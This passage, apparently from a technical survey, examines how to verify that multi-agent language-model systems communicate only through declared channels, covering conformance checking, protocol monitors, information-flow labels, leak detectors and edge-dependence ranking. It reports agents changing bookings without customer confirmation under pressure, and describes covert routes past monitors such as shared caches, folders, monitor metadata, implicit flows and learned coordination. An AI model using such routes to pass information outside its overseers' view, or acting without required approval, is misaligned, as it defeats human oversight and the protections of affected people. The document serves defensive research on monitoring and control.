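In the more recent *When Does the Dependency Graph Help Code-to-Architecture Mapping?*, Jabeen, Ericsson and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on a small labelled sample of files from each of ten open-source systems, then used them to assign the remaining files to modules. The best network, which used the dependencies between files as well as their names and contents, had an average F1 of 92.2% when every file counted equally and 83.5% when every module counted equally. On Chrome, which has 18,343 files, it scored 22 percentage points higher on the second measure than a network that didn't use dependencies. Some of the smaller differences between networks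 depended on the random seed used in training.

These scores are less reassuring for edges than for files. If each file has a 92% chance of being in the right module and errors are independent, both ends of an edge are right only about 85% of the time (0.92²). The lower score for modules suggests that small modules are recovered less accurately. An agent that runs rarely, as the Checker might, would likewise be harder to recover.

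In most multi-agent systems, developers can give each agent its own account and label its containers and sessions, so that the map can be looked up instead of guessed. Koschke and Simon likewise say of compilers that the reference architecture and the map are much easier to produce if developers plan for them while building the system.

### Comparing code with deployment

*CATMA* (Cao, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that compares two recovered graphs and uses no declared graph. One graph comes from the source code and configuration of a microservice application. The other is a state machine (a diagram of states and the events that lead from one to another) that the tool builds from the deployed application's network logs. The tool then lists every service or connection that appears in only one of the graphs.

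| Application | Services | Seen only at run time | Seen only in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springboot-Microservice | 9 | 0 | 16 |
| Microservice Sample | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Spring PetClinic | 12 | 1 | 26 |
| Piggy Metrics | 17 | 3 | 11 |
| Total | 45 | 6 | 54 |

CATMA lists three possible causes for an item seen only at run time. A third-party component may make the call implicitly, for example when a framework injects code while the program runs. The developers may have accidentally left an endpoint open after refactoring or testing. Or the code that makes the call may be outside the analyzed folder.

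Cao and colleagues name misconfiguration as a cause of items seen only in code, because it can stop other services from finding a service. They confirmed one misconfiguration, in the application Microservice Sample. The code sent data to a monitoring dashboard, but a wrong setting kept the dashboard from showing it. The developers accepted a fix. The application had a single item seen only in code, so this fault probably caused it.

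Misconfiguration probably doesn't explain most of the other 53. An application with 12 services and 26 misconfigured services or connections would hardly work. Limited test traffic is a more plausible cause. One unused feature can account for several items, since a service that nobody calls is missing along with all its connections. Cao and colleagues don't describe the requests they sent, so the share due to traffic is unknown. The state machine may also account for some items, since a small one represents the logs less accurately.

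The six items seen only at run time are stronger evidence because the traffic did occur, though its meaning can still be unclear. One is a connection from an outside user to Eureka, a registry that services use to find each other, with 38 requests for its front page. The developers may have exposed that page by mistake, or a tester may have opened it. CATMA can't distinguish these cases because it gives the same list of possible causes for every item missing from the same graph.

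### Merging the two graphs or comparing them

Earlier tools mostly merged evidence from code and from running systems. MicroART, for example, takes the list of services from deployment files and detects the connections at run time. A merged graph is more complete than one built from either source alone, so a passing check is more reliable. But merging discards the origin of each edge, so a reader can't tell whether a trace confirmed a flow or the code only permits it.

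Comparing the graphs preserves that information, but a comparison that leaves out the design misses any violation that appears in both graphs. If the code lets the Checker read the Researcher's documents and the trace shows that it does, CATMA would draw Researcher→Checker in black, the colour for items found in both models, and would highlight only the differences between them.

Keeping only the edges found in both graphs would be worse still, because it would throw out the administrator's shared disk.

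An engineer can avoid most of these losses by merging the graphs for the test against D and labelling each edge with its origin:

| Evidence | Edge in the design | Edge missing from the design |
|---|---|---|
| Code and traces | Works as planned | Violation in use |
| Code only | Unused so far, misconfigured or falsely reported | Possible violation |
| Traces only | Gap in the code analysis | Violation that the code analysis missed |
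| Neither | Absence | Nothing to report |

The typed models from 1997 can already hold calls extracted from the source and calls recorded during execution as separate types, and Murphy and colleagues combined them this way in the gcc study. One divergence looked less troublesome after they added the recorded calls, because those calls came from only two places in the code and led to the same function. They caution that such reasoning is only as reliable as the test data, which here came from a single program, an adventure game.

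### Judging a divergence

A divergence can mean the system is at fault, the design is out of date, or the recovery is wrong. In their compiler study, Koschke and Simon found that some unexpected differences came from mistakes in the reference architecture, and they removed these differences by adding to it. They also had to correct the recovery by refining the map and adding calls made through pointers, some of which they had to check by hand.

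Ruling out a recovery error first avoids repairing the system because of an edge that doesn't exist. For Researcher→Checker, the engineer would look up the events behind the edge and confirm that the process that read the document was the Checker, that the document came from the Researcher, and that no third agent had passed it on.

If the edge is real, the engineer has to find out why the design lacks it. In *On the Benefit of Automated Static Analysis*, Gleirscher, Golubitskiy and colleagues (2016) checked software architecture with five small and medium-sized companies. They first counted every forbidden dependency as a defect, then discussed each one with the company to exclude tolerated violations and correct the model. With this order, whoever wants to keep a dependency has to justify it. The opposite order would be risky, because anyone can make the check pass by adding each divergence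 to the design.

In the example, the system is at fault if the cached documents include the Researcher's notes. But if the documents are published articles, and the designers have since asked the Checker to verify quotations, the design is out of date. The designers can then declare the edge for published articles only. Schmidt and colleagues likewise note that changed requirements may call for a changed architecture.

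Accepting an exception should not mean accepting everything later sent along the same edge. The tools from 1997 let an engineer hide an edge until its classification or the source items behind it change. With traces, new events arrive every day, so a hidden edge would keep reappearing. Another feature of the tools suits traces better. The engineer describes the accepted items with a text pattern, and the tool shows how many items match. In gcc, one divergence came from 11 references, and a pattern explained seven of them. If the Checker read 40 cached documents in a week and 38 matched the pattern for published articles, the engineer would still have to explain the other two.

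Whoever makes these decisions has to know that the channel exists and why it matters. The leaders of OpenAI's response to the July outage did not know this.

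## Checking rules about message order and changing membership

Suppose the Checker in the example system may see a source document only after the Planner has approved it. The Planner sends its approval to the Researcher, which then sends the document to the Checker. No fixed graph can express this rule. If the declared graph contains the edge Researcher→Checker, the comparison accepts unapproved documents, and if the graph omits the edge, the comparison reports every approved document as a divergence.

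### Rules instead of a fixed set of edges

In such a design, the permitted edges depend on what has already happened. Let h be the history of events so far and D(h) the set of edges that the design permits after h. The claim is then that every message from a to b satisfies

(a, b) ∈ D(h)

where h is the history just before that message. A fixed graph is the special case in which D(h) never changes. Under the approval rule, D(h) contains the five original edges, plus Researcher→Checker while an approved document is waiting to go out.

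Changing membership causes a similar problem. Suppose a company runs 50 jobs at once, starts a new Researcher and a new Writer for each, and stops them when the job ends. The designers can't list these agents in advance, but they can state a rule about roles: a Researcher may send only to the Writer of the same job. This rule permits 50 of the 2,500 possible Researcher–Writer pairs. A graph with one node per role couldn't show which 50 are permitted.

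Marmsoler and Degenhardt (2017), in *Verifying Patterns of Dynamic Architectures Using Model Checking*, describe a changing system as a sequence of configurations. Each configuration lists the active components, the messages at their ports and the connections between those ports. A rule in temporal logic then constrains the whole sequence. For the 50 jobs it could be

□ (r is connected to w ⇒ r and w are active, and job(r) = job(w))

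for every Researcher r and Writer w, where □ means "at every moment". Marmsoler and Petrovska use their run-time monitors for rules of this kind, because they consider static analysis a poor fit when the architecture changes with the state of the components.

Such rules are easier to get wrong than a graph. Marmsoler and Degenhardt used a model checker, a program that explores every state of a finite model, to test whether the rules of three well-known design patterns guarantee their intended properties. They found ambiguities and missing constraints in all three. The approval rule could easily have a gap too. If it requires only some earlier approval, the first approval opens the channel permanently.

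Rules about roles also need a default for pairs of roles that no rule mentions. San Martín, Vieira de Camargo and Angulo (2024), in *Architectural Conformance Checking for MAPE-K-based Self-Adaptive Systems*, check systems that adjust themselves through feedback loops. Each loop can have a Monitor, an Analyzer, a Planner and an Executor, which share a store of knowledge. Their example is a wall-following robot with one loop that steers it and a second that tunes the first. The design has 26 rules that require a connection and 8 that forbid one, and it disallows any interaction that no rule mentions. A claim that components communicate only through declared channels depends on that default, because nobody can list every forbidden connection in advance. The 26 requirements are used to detect missing connections. Since San Martín and colleagues recover the architecture from code, their rules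 cover which components may communicate but not the order of messages.

### One protocol and a monitor for each participant

With multiparty session types, a designer writes one global type that specifies which messages the roles may exchange and in what order. An algorithm then projects it to a local type for each role, containing only the messages that role sends or receives. In *Monitoring Networks through Multiparty Session Types*, Bocchi, Chen and colleagues place a trusted monitor beside each participant to check the participant's messages against its local type.

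Their example is a cash machine with a client, an authenticator and a payment server. The global type has these steps:

1. The client sends its login details to the authenticator.
2. The authenticator tells the server and the client whether the login succeeded. If it failed, the session ends.
3. The server sends the client the account balance.
4. The client withdraws money, deposits money or quits. After a withdrawal or a deposit, the session returns to step 3.

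The server's local type starts at step 2 because the server takes no part in step 1. If a client asks for a withdrawal before the login succeeds, the server's monitor rejects the message. A fixed graph would accept it because the client is allowed to send to the server later. Types can also constrain values, for example by requiring a withdrawal to be positive and no larger than the balance.

To handle changing membership, participants invite each other to take roles in a session. Every message carries the session's identifier, so one program can play the same role in two sessions without mixing them up. The monitors check the invitations as well as the messages.

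Bocchi and colleagues prove that if every participant has a monitor, or has passed an equivalent check of its code, the network follows the global protocol. They also prove that monitors don't change the behaviour of participants that already follow it. *On the Monitorability of Session Types, in Theory and Practice (Extended Version)* (2021) separates this second property from a monitor's ability to detect incorrect participants. A monitor that never interferes with correct participants may still miss some incorrect ones, and a conformance check depends on catching those.

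The participants can enforce an order only if they can observe it. Suppose the Researcher may send a document only after the Writer has sent its draft to the Checker. The Researcher neither sends nor receives the draft, so neither it nor its monitor can detect when the Writer has sent it. The designers have to add a message that informs the Researcher.

Some methods add such messages automatically. *Monitoring Blackbox Implementations of Multiparty Session Protocols* (van den Heuvel, Pérez and Dobre, 2023) describes how to monitor components whose code nobody can inspect, which resembles the situation with a language model. In its example, a server tells a client either to log in or to quit. To log in, the client sends a password to an authorization service, which reports the result to the server. If the server chooses "quit", the authorization service receives no ordinary message about it,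 and most theories of session types can't handle such a protocol. The monitors solve this problem by forwarding the server's choice directly to the authorization service, although the original protocol has no such message. By the definition used here this is a new channel, so the design has to declare it.

### Protocols for language-model agents

Several researchers applied these ideas to agents in 2026. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) starts from message sequence charts, a standard kind of diagram with a line for each participant and an arrow for each message. Its system, ZipperGen, turns one workflow for the whole group into a separate program for each agent. In these programs, a call to a language model is a function that takes inputs and returns outputs of fixed types. The model can supply the text of a message or the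 answer to a yes-or-no condition, but the workflow determines who receives what. The model therefore can't freely choose where messages go, as it could in the systems where static analysis was uninformative.

Bollig and colleagues prove that the generated programs produce the same complete runs as the workflow, apart from added control messages, and that no run can get stuck waiting. If the workflow places a human approval before an action, the generated programs preserve that order. The proof assumes that each ordered pair of agents has its own queue, which delivers messages in the order they were sent. It doesn't cover what a tool does outside the queues, and Bollig and colleagues acknowledge that some actions may affect external state.

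This matters for an example given by Bollig and colleagues. They describe two models that diagnose a patient from the same notes, and say that the models' first assessments are independent and that this needs no enforcement at run time. That is correct for the messages, but if both assessments used a search tool with a shared cache, the one that ran first could affect the other.

The added control messages can also create edges. In another workflow, a Planner decides whether a plan needs review, and an Orchestrator later combines the results. The written workflow has no message from the Planner to the Orchestrator, so ZipperGen adds a one-bit message indicating whether the Orchestrator should wait for a review. An engineer who copied the declared graph from the written messages would find an undeclared edge in the traces.

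The ZipperGen evaluation tested whether models can write valid workflows. Six models each had ten runs at distributing an arithmetic problem among three calculators, with up to eight tries per run. Three models never produced a workflow that ZipperGen accepted. The other three produced 28 accepted workflows, all of which ran, and 22 gave the right answer. The experiment didn't measure whether agents communicated by other routes.

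*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) adds conditions on what an agent knows about the past. In its example, a Committer may merge a code change only if the latest test result it knows of is a pass for that change. Each message carries a record of the events its sender knew about, and the receiver merges this record with its own. Messages may arrive out of order, but every message must carry the record.

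Bollig proves that the monitor evaluates each condition correctly, given what the agent could have known. If a test has failed but news of the failure hasn't reached the Committer, the Committer is allowed to merge. An engineer who later sorts all events by time would see a merge after a failure and might report a violation. The same problem arises with the approval rule if the Planner can withdraw an approval. The designers have to specify whether the channel closes when the Planner sends the withdrawal or when the Researcher receives it, because no monitor at the Researcher can enforce closure at the time of sending.

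In the code-review example, monitoring took about 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. The largest configuration Bollig tested added 58 kilobytes. He also asked a coding agent to write two workflows, three times each, and all six final versions worked. In one of them, the last agent in a chain of four reported the result of a coin toss recorded by the first, although the ordinary messages contained only a meaningless token. The monitor's own data had carried the result, so designers have to consider what that data reveals.

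*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) applies a protocol to a single agent. Developers declare in which state each tool is available, and the program offers the model only the tools for the current state and rejects any other call before the tool runs. Sikaroudi tested a rule that an airline's agent must get an explicit "yes" from the customer before it changes a booking. Simulated customers pressured the agent by telling it to "just do it and stop asking".

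| Model | Agent | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 29 of 128 | 112 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 0 of 128 | 105 of 128 |
| gpt-4.1 | Standard | 13 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 0 of 50 | 22 of 50 |

The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because the program and the measurement use the same test for a "yes". Sikaroudi acknowledges that this test would accept "yes, but not that one". The standard agent's violations are better evidence, since he read the customer message that preceded each of 49 violations and found only two doubtful cases. In the first set of runs with Haiku, 8 of the 13 tasks with a violation still received full marks, because the booking ended up correct. Similarly, a correct final answer from the example system wouldn't show that its agents had used only permitted channels.

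Developers could use this method to withhold the tool that sends documents to the Checker until the Planner approves. If the agent also has a shell in every state, it may be able to send the document without approval. Sikaroudi makes no claim about channels between agents and leaves protocols for several agents to future work.

### Alignments and fitness

Engineers often have only a log of past runs. They can compare it with a protocol using alignments, a technique from process mining, which studies event logs from activities such as handling insurance claims. An alignment pairs the recorded run with a complete run that the protocol permits. The best alignment leaves the fewest events unmatched across the two runs.

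Take the original design, without the approval rule. The protocol's shortest complete run has four messages, and the recorded run has one more:

| Recorded run | Protocol | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planner→Researcher | Planner→Researcher | 0 |
| Researcher→Writer | Researcher→Writer | 0 |
| Researcher→Checker | (no match) | 1 |
| Writer→Checker | Writer→Checker | 0 |
| Checker→Planner | Checker→Planner | 0 |

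Fitness compares this cost with the cost if nothing matched, which is the number of recorded events plus the length of the protocol's shortest complete run:

fitness = 1 − 1/(5 + 4) ≈ 0.89

The run gets this seemingly good score even though it contains the message that the design forbids. A harmless run that stops before the Checker reports back scores lower. It has three recorded events and one missing event, so its fitness is 1 − 1/(3 + 4) ≈ 0.86.

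The violation also lowers fitness less as runs get longer. If the protocol allows repeated rounds, a run with 100 permitted messages and one forbidden message has a fitness of 1 − 1/(101 + 4) ≈ 0.99. Averaging over runs shrinks the effect further. If 990 of 1,000 runs are perfect and ten look like the one in the table, the average fitness is about 0.999, even though the Checker has received the Researcher's notes ten times.

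Fitness measures how well a protocol describes everyday work. The claim that agents communicate *only* as declared requires that no messages occurred when the design did not permit them, but here ten did.

Counting the extra messages in an alignment can miss a violation. Suppose the approval rule applies and the Researcher sends a document without approval. One alignment treats the document as an extra message, while another treats it as permitted and reports a missing approval. Each has one mismatch, so software may return either. If it returns the second, an engineer who counts only extra messages gets zero. It is safer to test each message directly against D(h) and use the alignment to see where the run departed from the protocol.

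The count also has to distinguish messages that arrived from attempts that a monitor blocked. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) records both but treats them differently. A blocked attempt belongs in the audit history, but it doesn't make the claim false because it had no effect.

### Events that a monitor never receives

All of these methods judge only the events they receive, so a system that conforms to a protocol may still communicate outside it. Ferrando states the conditions under which a monitor can prevent every forbidden effect. Every effect must pass through a point where the monitor can hold it, and the monitor must track which effects have already occurred. It must reject every forbidden effect, and each rejection must stop the effect. A single tool call that bypasses the monitored interface violates the first condition.

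A monitor can also receive an event without the details it needs. If two histories require different verdicts but look the same to a monitor, it cannot judge both correctly. Ferrando tested this with a rule that an agent may report on an incident only after approval for that incident. His test had eight requests to send a report, six of them unsafe. With full information, the monitors blocked all six and allowed the other two. When he removed the incident identifiers, one unsafe report got through because the monitors could not tell which incident had been approved. When the monitor received only the tool calls, without the approvals, it blocked both legitimate reports. This is a small, constructed test, but the same problem can occur in the example. Each approval event has to name the document, or the monitor will treat approval of one document as approval of all of them.

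A run can pass every test described here and still violate the claim. Suppose the Researcher saves its notes in the document cache before any approval, and the Checker opens them. The recorded messages are Planner→Researcher, Researcher→Writer, Writer→Checker and Checker→Planner. Each local monitor accepts its part, the count of forbidden messages is zero and the fitness is 1. If an observation point records reads and writes of the cache, the designers can add them to the protocol, but that covers only the cache and no other shared resource.

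## Information carried inside permitted messages

Even with a complete log in which every message follows a declared edge at a permitted time, an agent may learn something that the designers wanted to keep from it. The claim R ⊆ D covers only who can reach whom. Suppose the Researcher reads a hospital's file and sends the Writer a note that includes a patient's name. An engineer can ask three separate questions about the note:

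- Is the edge declared? Yes, the design permits Researcher→Writer.
- May this information travel on it? No, if the designers wanted only published findings to go to the Writer.
- Did the Writer use it? Perhaps not, since the draft might have been the same without the name.

Which answers matter depends on what the design is meant to protect. If it is meant to protect the patient's privacy, the harm is done once the name reaches the Writer, even if the Writer ignores it. The Checker's independence is compromised only if the Researcher's notes affect its verdict.

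### Why text blurs the questions

In ordinary software, a whole-number field can carry the size of a trial but not a description of a patient. Agents mostly exchange free text, and a single free-text field can carry any fact the sender has read. Declaring a channel therefore puts almost no limit on what information can be sent through it.

Searching messages for protected phrases can miss disclosures that a model has reworded. "Pending harassment lawsuit" might become "the director is due in court", which shares no important word with the original. It is also unclear how vague a paraphrase has to be before it stops disclosing the fact. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) used a language model to score disclosures from 0 to 1, and it gave the vaguer phrase "pending legal matter" a score of 0.8 for disclosing the lawsuit.

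Messages can also open new routes between agents. Suppose the Planner tells the Researcher to "put results in the shared folder". The Researcher tells the Writer where the results are, the Writer mentions the folder in its draft, and the Checker opens the folder. All three messages used declared edges, but they created the undeclared edge Researcher→Checker. This route doesn't appear in the code, which contains only a general tool for reading and writing files. Similarly, notes in OpenAI's repository led other agents to start using the repository as a message board. Restricting which folders each agent can open would reliably close the route, whereas deleting the Planner's instruction would not, because the next message could name a different folder.

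### Information-flow labels

Information-flow control attaches a label to data and carries it along as programs process the data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this to agents. One of their labels is the set of permitted readers. In the example it works as follows, with P, R, W and C standing for the four agents:

1. **Label the source.** Published articles get the label {P, R, W, C}. A confidential file gets {P, R, W}, because the Checker may not see it.
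2. **Join the labels at each model call.** A model's output may depend on anything in its input, so only agents that may read every input may read the output. If the Researcher has read an article and the file, its notes get {P, R, W, C} ∩ {P, R, W} = {P, R, W}.
3. **Check at the receiver.** Before a message goes out, a program tests whether the receiver is in the set. The notes may go to the Writer but not to the Checker.
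4. **Declassify.** Someone, or a rule that someone has approved, relaxes the label when release is safe.

A second kind of label records the set of parties who may have influenced the data, and joining two of these labels takes the union of their sets. The system can then refuse an important action if untrusted text may have prompted it. This could stop a web page from directing the Researcher to the shared folder, but it could not stop the Planner from doing so, because the system trusts the Planner's instructions.

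In the model of Costa and colleagues, data also keeps its label when it is stored, and each tool has a list of what it may read and write. A confidential document in the cache would still carry its label when the Checker requested it on Thursday. But a shell's list has to include every file the account can reach, so labels spread to all those files.

### FIDES and CaMeL

FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, is designed to keep restrictive labels out of an agent's context. When a tool returns data that would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the data. If it needs information from the data, it can query an isolated second model that has no tools.

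FIDES can also restrict the second model's answer to a fixed type, such as yes or no, and record the type in the label. A policy may then allow a one-bit answer where it would block free text. But joining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, so the label doesn't show how many answers the agent has collected. Twenty yes-or-no answers can carry 20 bits, enough to identify one value among about a million. A policy that relies on types should also limit the number of questions.

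The guarantee covers data that tools copy, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. If the Researcher writes to the Writer only when the confidential file reports a death, the arrival of any message reveals the death. Costa and colleagues call this an implicit flow and consider a ban on such flows too restrictive, because it would forbid almost every action with visible effects once an agent had used a tool that might read secret data. Their model also excludes timing, so passing the label check does not establish noninterference.

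CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) separates the plan from the data. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, one model writes a plan from the user's request alone, and a second model, which has no tools, processes untrusted data. An interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks each tool call against the policy before making it. The plans are written in a subset of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that features such as exceptions, which let an error change what runs next, prevent strong guarantees about information flow.

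### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings. They compared it with a basic planner, which puts every tool result straight into the model's context. With GPT-4o and no attack under way, the planners completed these percentages of tasks (the last column weights the settings equally):

| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
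|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Basic, with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| FIDES, with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

With checks on both, FIDES's completion rate is about 8 percentage points higher than the basic planner's. But moving from an unchecked basic planner to FIDES with checks lowers the rate from 84% to 50%. Costa and colleagues also report a loss of only 6.3%, but that figure comes from a stronger model, o1, with the checks switched off.

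In return, the checks stopped every attack in which planted text tried to redirect the agent. The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the basic planner without the checks. Some of the lost tasks are unavoidable because the policy exists to prevent agents from acting on untrusted text, and many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions.

These figures are weaker evidence about secrecy between agents. In this test, FIDES hid data only when it was untrusted, not when it was confidential, and each task had one planner instead of a group of agents.

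Evidence is mixed on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes its performance as comparable to an undefended system's. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that a rival system, ELBA, completed roughly twice as many of AgentDojo's Slack tasks as CaMeL when policies were enforced, and about 15% more when they were not. This suggests that enforcement prevents CaMeL from completing many Slack tasks, but there are only 21 user tasks in that setting, and the paper's purpose is to present ELBA.

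### Over-labelling

Suppose the Researcher opens the confidential file, finds nothing useful, and sends the Writer a figure from a published article. The file is now part of the Researcher's context, so the message gets the label {P, R, W}. The Writer's draft inherits that label, and the check stops it from reaching the Checker even though it contains nothing from the file. If the Researcher keeps its memory, next week's drafts will be blocked too. Only declassification can relax a label, because joining labels can only make them more restrictive.

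When an ordinary program adds two numbers, the result depends only on those two numbers. A language model reads its whole context at once, and no comparable rule identifies which parts affected the answer. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls this an open challenge and warns of "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every label.

Over-labelling appears to be common. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested FIDES on 140 scenarios in which no information passed from source to destination, and FIDES flagged 94 of them. FIDES also missed 23 of 40 implicit flows. NeuroTaint, the tool introduced in the same paper, flagged one of the 140 and missed three of the 40. But in 14 scenarios with several sources or overlapping topics, NeuroTaint raised a false alarm every time, while FIDES raised nine. Because the comparison comes from the researchers who presented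 NeuroTaint, the scenarios may favour it.

The loss of usefulness also depends on how the agents are connected. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated label spread without a language model, on 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls each. It measured loss as the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one, which is only a rough guide to how many tasks would fail. Across nine arrangements, losses were lower when more agents were directly connected, with a rank correlation of −0.96 between connection density and loss. A message relayed through another agent adds its label to that agent, which a direct connection avoids.

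Adding connections is an unattractive remedy for someone checking declared channels, because each new connection leaves fewer edges that could count as violations. Gregory and colleagues found that giving the sensitive tools to a few agents also helps, and it needs no extra edges. In the example, the designers could add an agent whose only job is to read confidential files and report what the others need. Even with ideal connections, labels spread enough in the simulation that Gregory and colleagues consider declassification necessary.

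A system can remove an unnecessary label by regenerating the text without the confidential input. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues, which finds the inputs that influenced a response and reruns the model on those alone. If the Researcher can produce equally good notes without the file, the new notes don't need its label.

Another way is to estimate which inputs affected the output and drop the labels from the rest. *Sightline* (2026) reports that its method, using the small model Qwen3-8B, removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels on AgentDojo, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. The next best method removed 38.3%. This may be a good trade-off for a low-risk system, but each miss can let confidential text through, so the labels are no longer guaranteed to cover every flow. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) discusses labelling smaller parts of the context,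 such as text from each website, and asking people to authorise releases. Smaller labels help only if the system can tell which parts affected the output.

### Detecting leaked meaning

A second model can read each message and judge whether it discloses a protected fact, instead of tracking where the message came from. This judge would allow the figure from the published article, because the figure reveals nothing about the confidential file. To study how leakage depends on the arrangement of agents, Ogundoyin and Ikram first searched for exact matches and structured identifiers, then used such a judge.

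They took 485 scenarios from corporate, financial, healthcare and legal work, each with a protected value and rules about who may receive it. They ran every scenario with a coordinator and one worker, then in five larger arrangements: a seven-agent star, fully connected groups of four, seven and ten, and a seven-agent hierarchy. The tasks and permissions stayed the same, so none of the added agents was entitled to the value. All the main runs used the model Qwen3-32B in LangGraph. The ranges below cover ordinary runs and two simulated levels of attack:

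| Arrangement | Scenarios in which an added agent received the value |
|---|---|
| Two agents | 0%, because there is no added agent |
| Star of seven | 34.4–38.6% |
| Fully connected, four to ten agents | 43.1–47.8% |
| Hierarchy of seven | 49.9–52.2% |

The share of scenarios with an unauthorised disclosure anywhere barely changed across arrangements, ranging from 60.6% to 62.8%. The arrangement mainly affected which agents received the value. Even without an attack, the value reached an added agent in 49.9% of scenarios in the hierarchy. A check of the declared graph would accept these messages if they followed the arrangement's connections.

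Ogundoyin and Ikram also report that the value reached some unauthorised recipient in 84% to 86% of cases, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. By their definitions, this share should not exceed the share of cases with any unauthorised disclosure, unless the two percentages measure different things.

The order of the arrangements didn't hold for every model or framework. Across the larger arrangements, ordinary runs with GPT-5-mini leaked to an added agent in 57.1% to 65.8% of scenarios, and runs with Gemini-3.7-Flash in 9.3% to 11.5%. In the hierarchy, the framework AutoGen leaked in 34.0% of runs when an added agent was one message away from the agent that first held the value, and in 2.8% when another agent had to pass the value on. LangGraph leaked in 55.9% and 60.3% of runs in the same two cases. Ogundoyin and Ikram suggest that LangGraph's shared state kept the value available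 to later agents, though they haven't ruled out other causes. If they are right, some of these apparent relays were direct flows through shared state, and the recovered graph should show them as separate edges.

The judge did well on the 299 hand-labelled cases that the researchers used to set its threshold. It found 30 of 32 leaks and raised three false alarms on 267 harmless cases, so 91% of its alarms were correct. But leaks made up 11% of that sample, and they may be much rarer in deployment. Suppose a detector finds 90% of leaks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless messages:

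| Leaks in 10,000 messages | Leaks found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 20 | 18 | about 100 | 15% |
| 1 | 0.9 | about 100 | 1% |

With 20 leaks, a reviewer would have to read about 118 flagged messages to find 18 of the leaks, and would miss the other two. This may be acceptable for an audit, but it would be a poor basis for automatic blocking, because more than five of every six blocked messages would be harmless.

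Labels can reduce false alarms. If they show that only 500 of the 10,000 messages could contain anything from a protected source, the detector needs to check only those. If all 20 leaks are among them, it still finds 18 but raises only about five false alarms, so almost four in five of its alarms are correct. Over-labelling reduces this advantage by adding harmless messages to the 500, and any flow that the labels miss never reaches the detector.

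Some kinds of facts are also much harder to detect than others. Ogundoyin and Ikram built a filter, RECONS, that alters protected values unless the recipient is allowed to have them. On test scenarios not used in development, it reduced the share of protected values exposed from 96.7% to 29.25%. Of the 10,116 remaining exposures, 9,657 (95.5%) occurred because the filter did not detect the value. Facts that depend on context, such as diagnoses and legal strategies, remained exposed 55.7% of the time, compared with 17.6% for values such as names and addresses.

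RECONS and a filter that removes every detected value left similar shares exposed (28.3% for the filter), but RECONS kept 94.1% of the permitted disclosures, while the filter kept only 20.5%. The comparison of permitted disclosures rests on only ten scenarios in which any disclosure was permitted.

A permitted message can also carry content hidden from its readers, so a conforming graph does not certify the content of its messages.

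### How much the system depends on a message

In the example, Planner→Writer might carry only a request to begin while Researcher→Writer carries every fact in the draft, yet the declared graph shows both connections as identical arrows. Li and colleagues' MESA method ranks connections by the harm a corrupted message could do, and they tested how well a connection's position in the graph predicts that harm.

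MESA combines six features of the graph, such as how many shortest paths use an edge, with two tests on normal runs. One test removes an edge. The other keeps the edge but replaces its messages with uninformative filler:

dependence on an edge = accuracy with real messages − accuracy with filler

If the system answers 18 of 20 tasks correctly with real messages and 12 of 20 with filler, its dependence on that edge is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.

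To check the rankings, Li and colleagues replaced the messages on one edge at a time with plausible falsehoods and counted how often a correct result became wrong. In a customer-service system whose agents each held different facts, the most damaging 20% of edges accounted for 59% of the successful attacks. An operator who could monitor only 10% of the edges would cover these shares of the attacks:

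| How the operator chooses edges | Successful attacks covered |
|---|---|
| At random | 15.5% |
| By graph features alone | 16.9% |
| By MESA's full score | 33.9% |
| By the actual attack results | 39.6% |

At this budget, ranking by position in the graph was barely better than chance, and most of the improvement came from observing how the system used its messages. The customer-service set had only 20 tasks, so one changed answer moves the measured accuracy by at least five percentage points. MESA requires a declared graph whose connections persist from run to run, so it cannot rank a route that an agent opens once by following an instruction.

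A receiver can have a low dependence score even if it used the message, because it may have the same information from another source. Li and colleagues found corruption much less damaging in debates where every agent had the same question. Its average success rate there was at most about 7%, compared with up to 35% in customer service. In the example, if an engineer replaces the draft on Writer→Checker with filler and the Checker still comments on the number of patients in the trial, the Checker must have another source. That source could be the shared cache, and the engineer can test for it.

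## Learned couplings and dependence without a message

The Checker may also produce the number of patients without having received it from anyone. If its model learned about the trial in training, it can give the figure even when the draft is filler and the cache is empty. A learned coupling is a relation between agents' behaviour that comes from what their models learned, rather than from anything passed between the agents while they run.

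Two agents may run on the same weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model), or on different models trained on much of the same text. Developers may also have trained the agents together. If they rewarded two agents for never using a server at the same moment, one might learn to use it in odd minutes and the other in even minutes. In deployment, the agents would then avoid using the server at the same time without exchanging anything.

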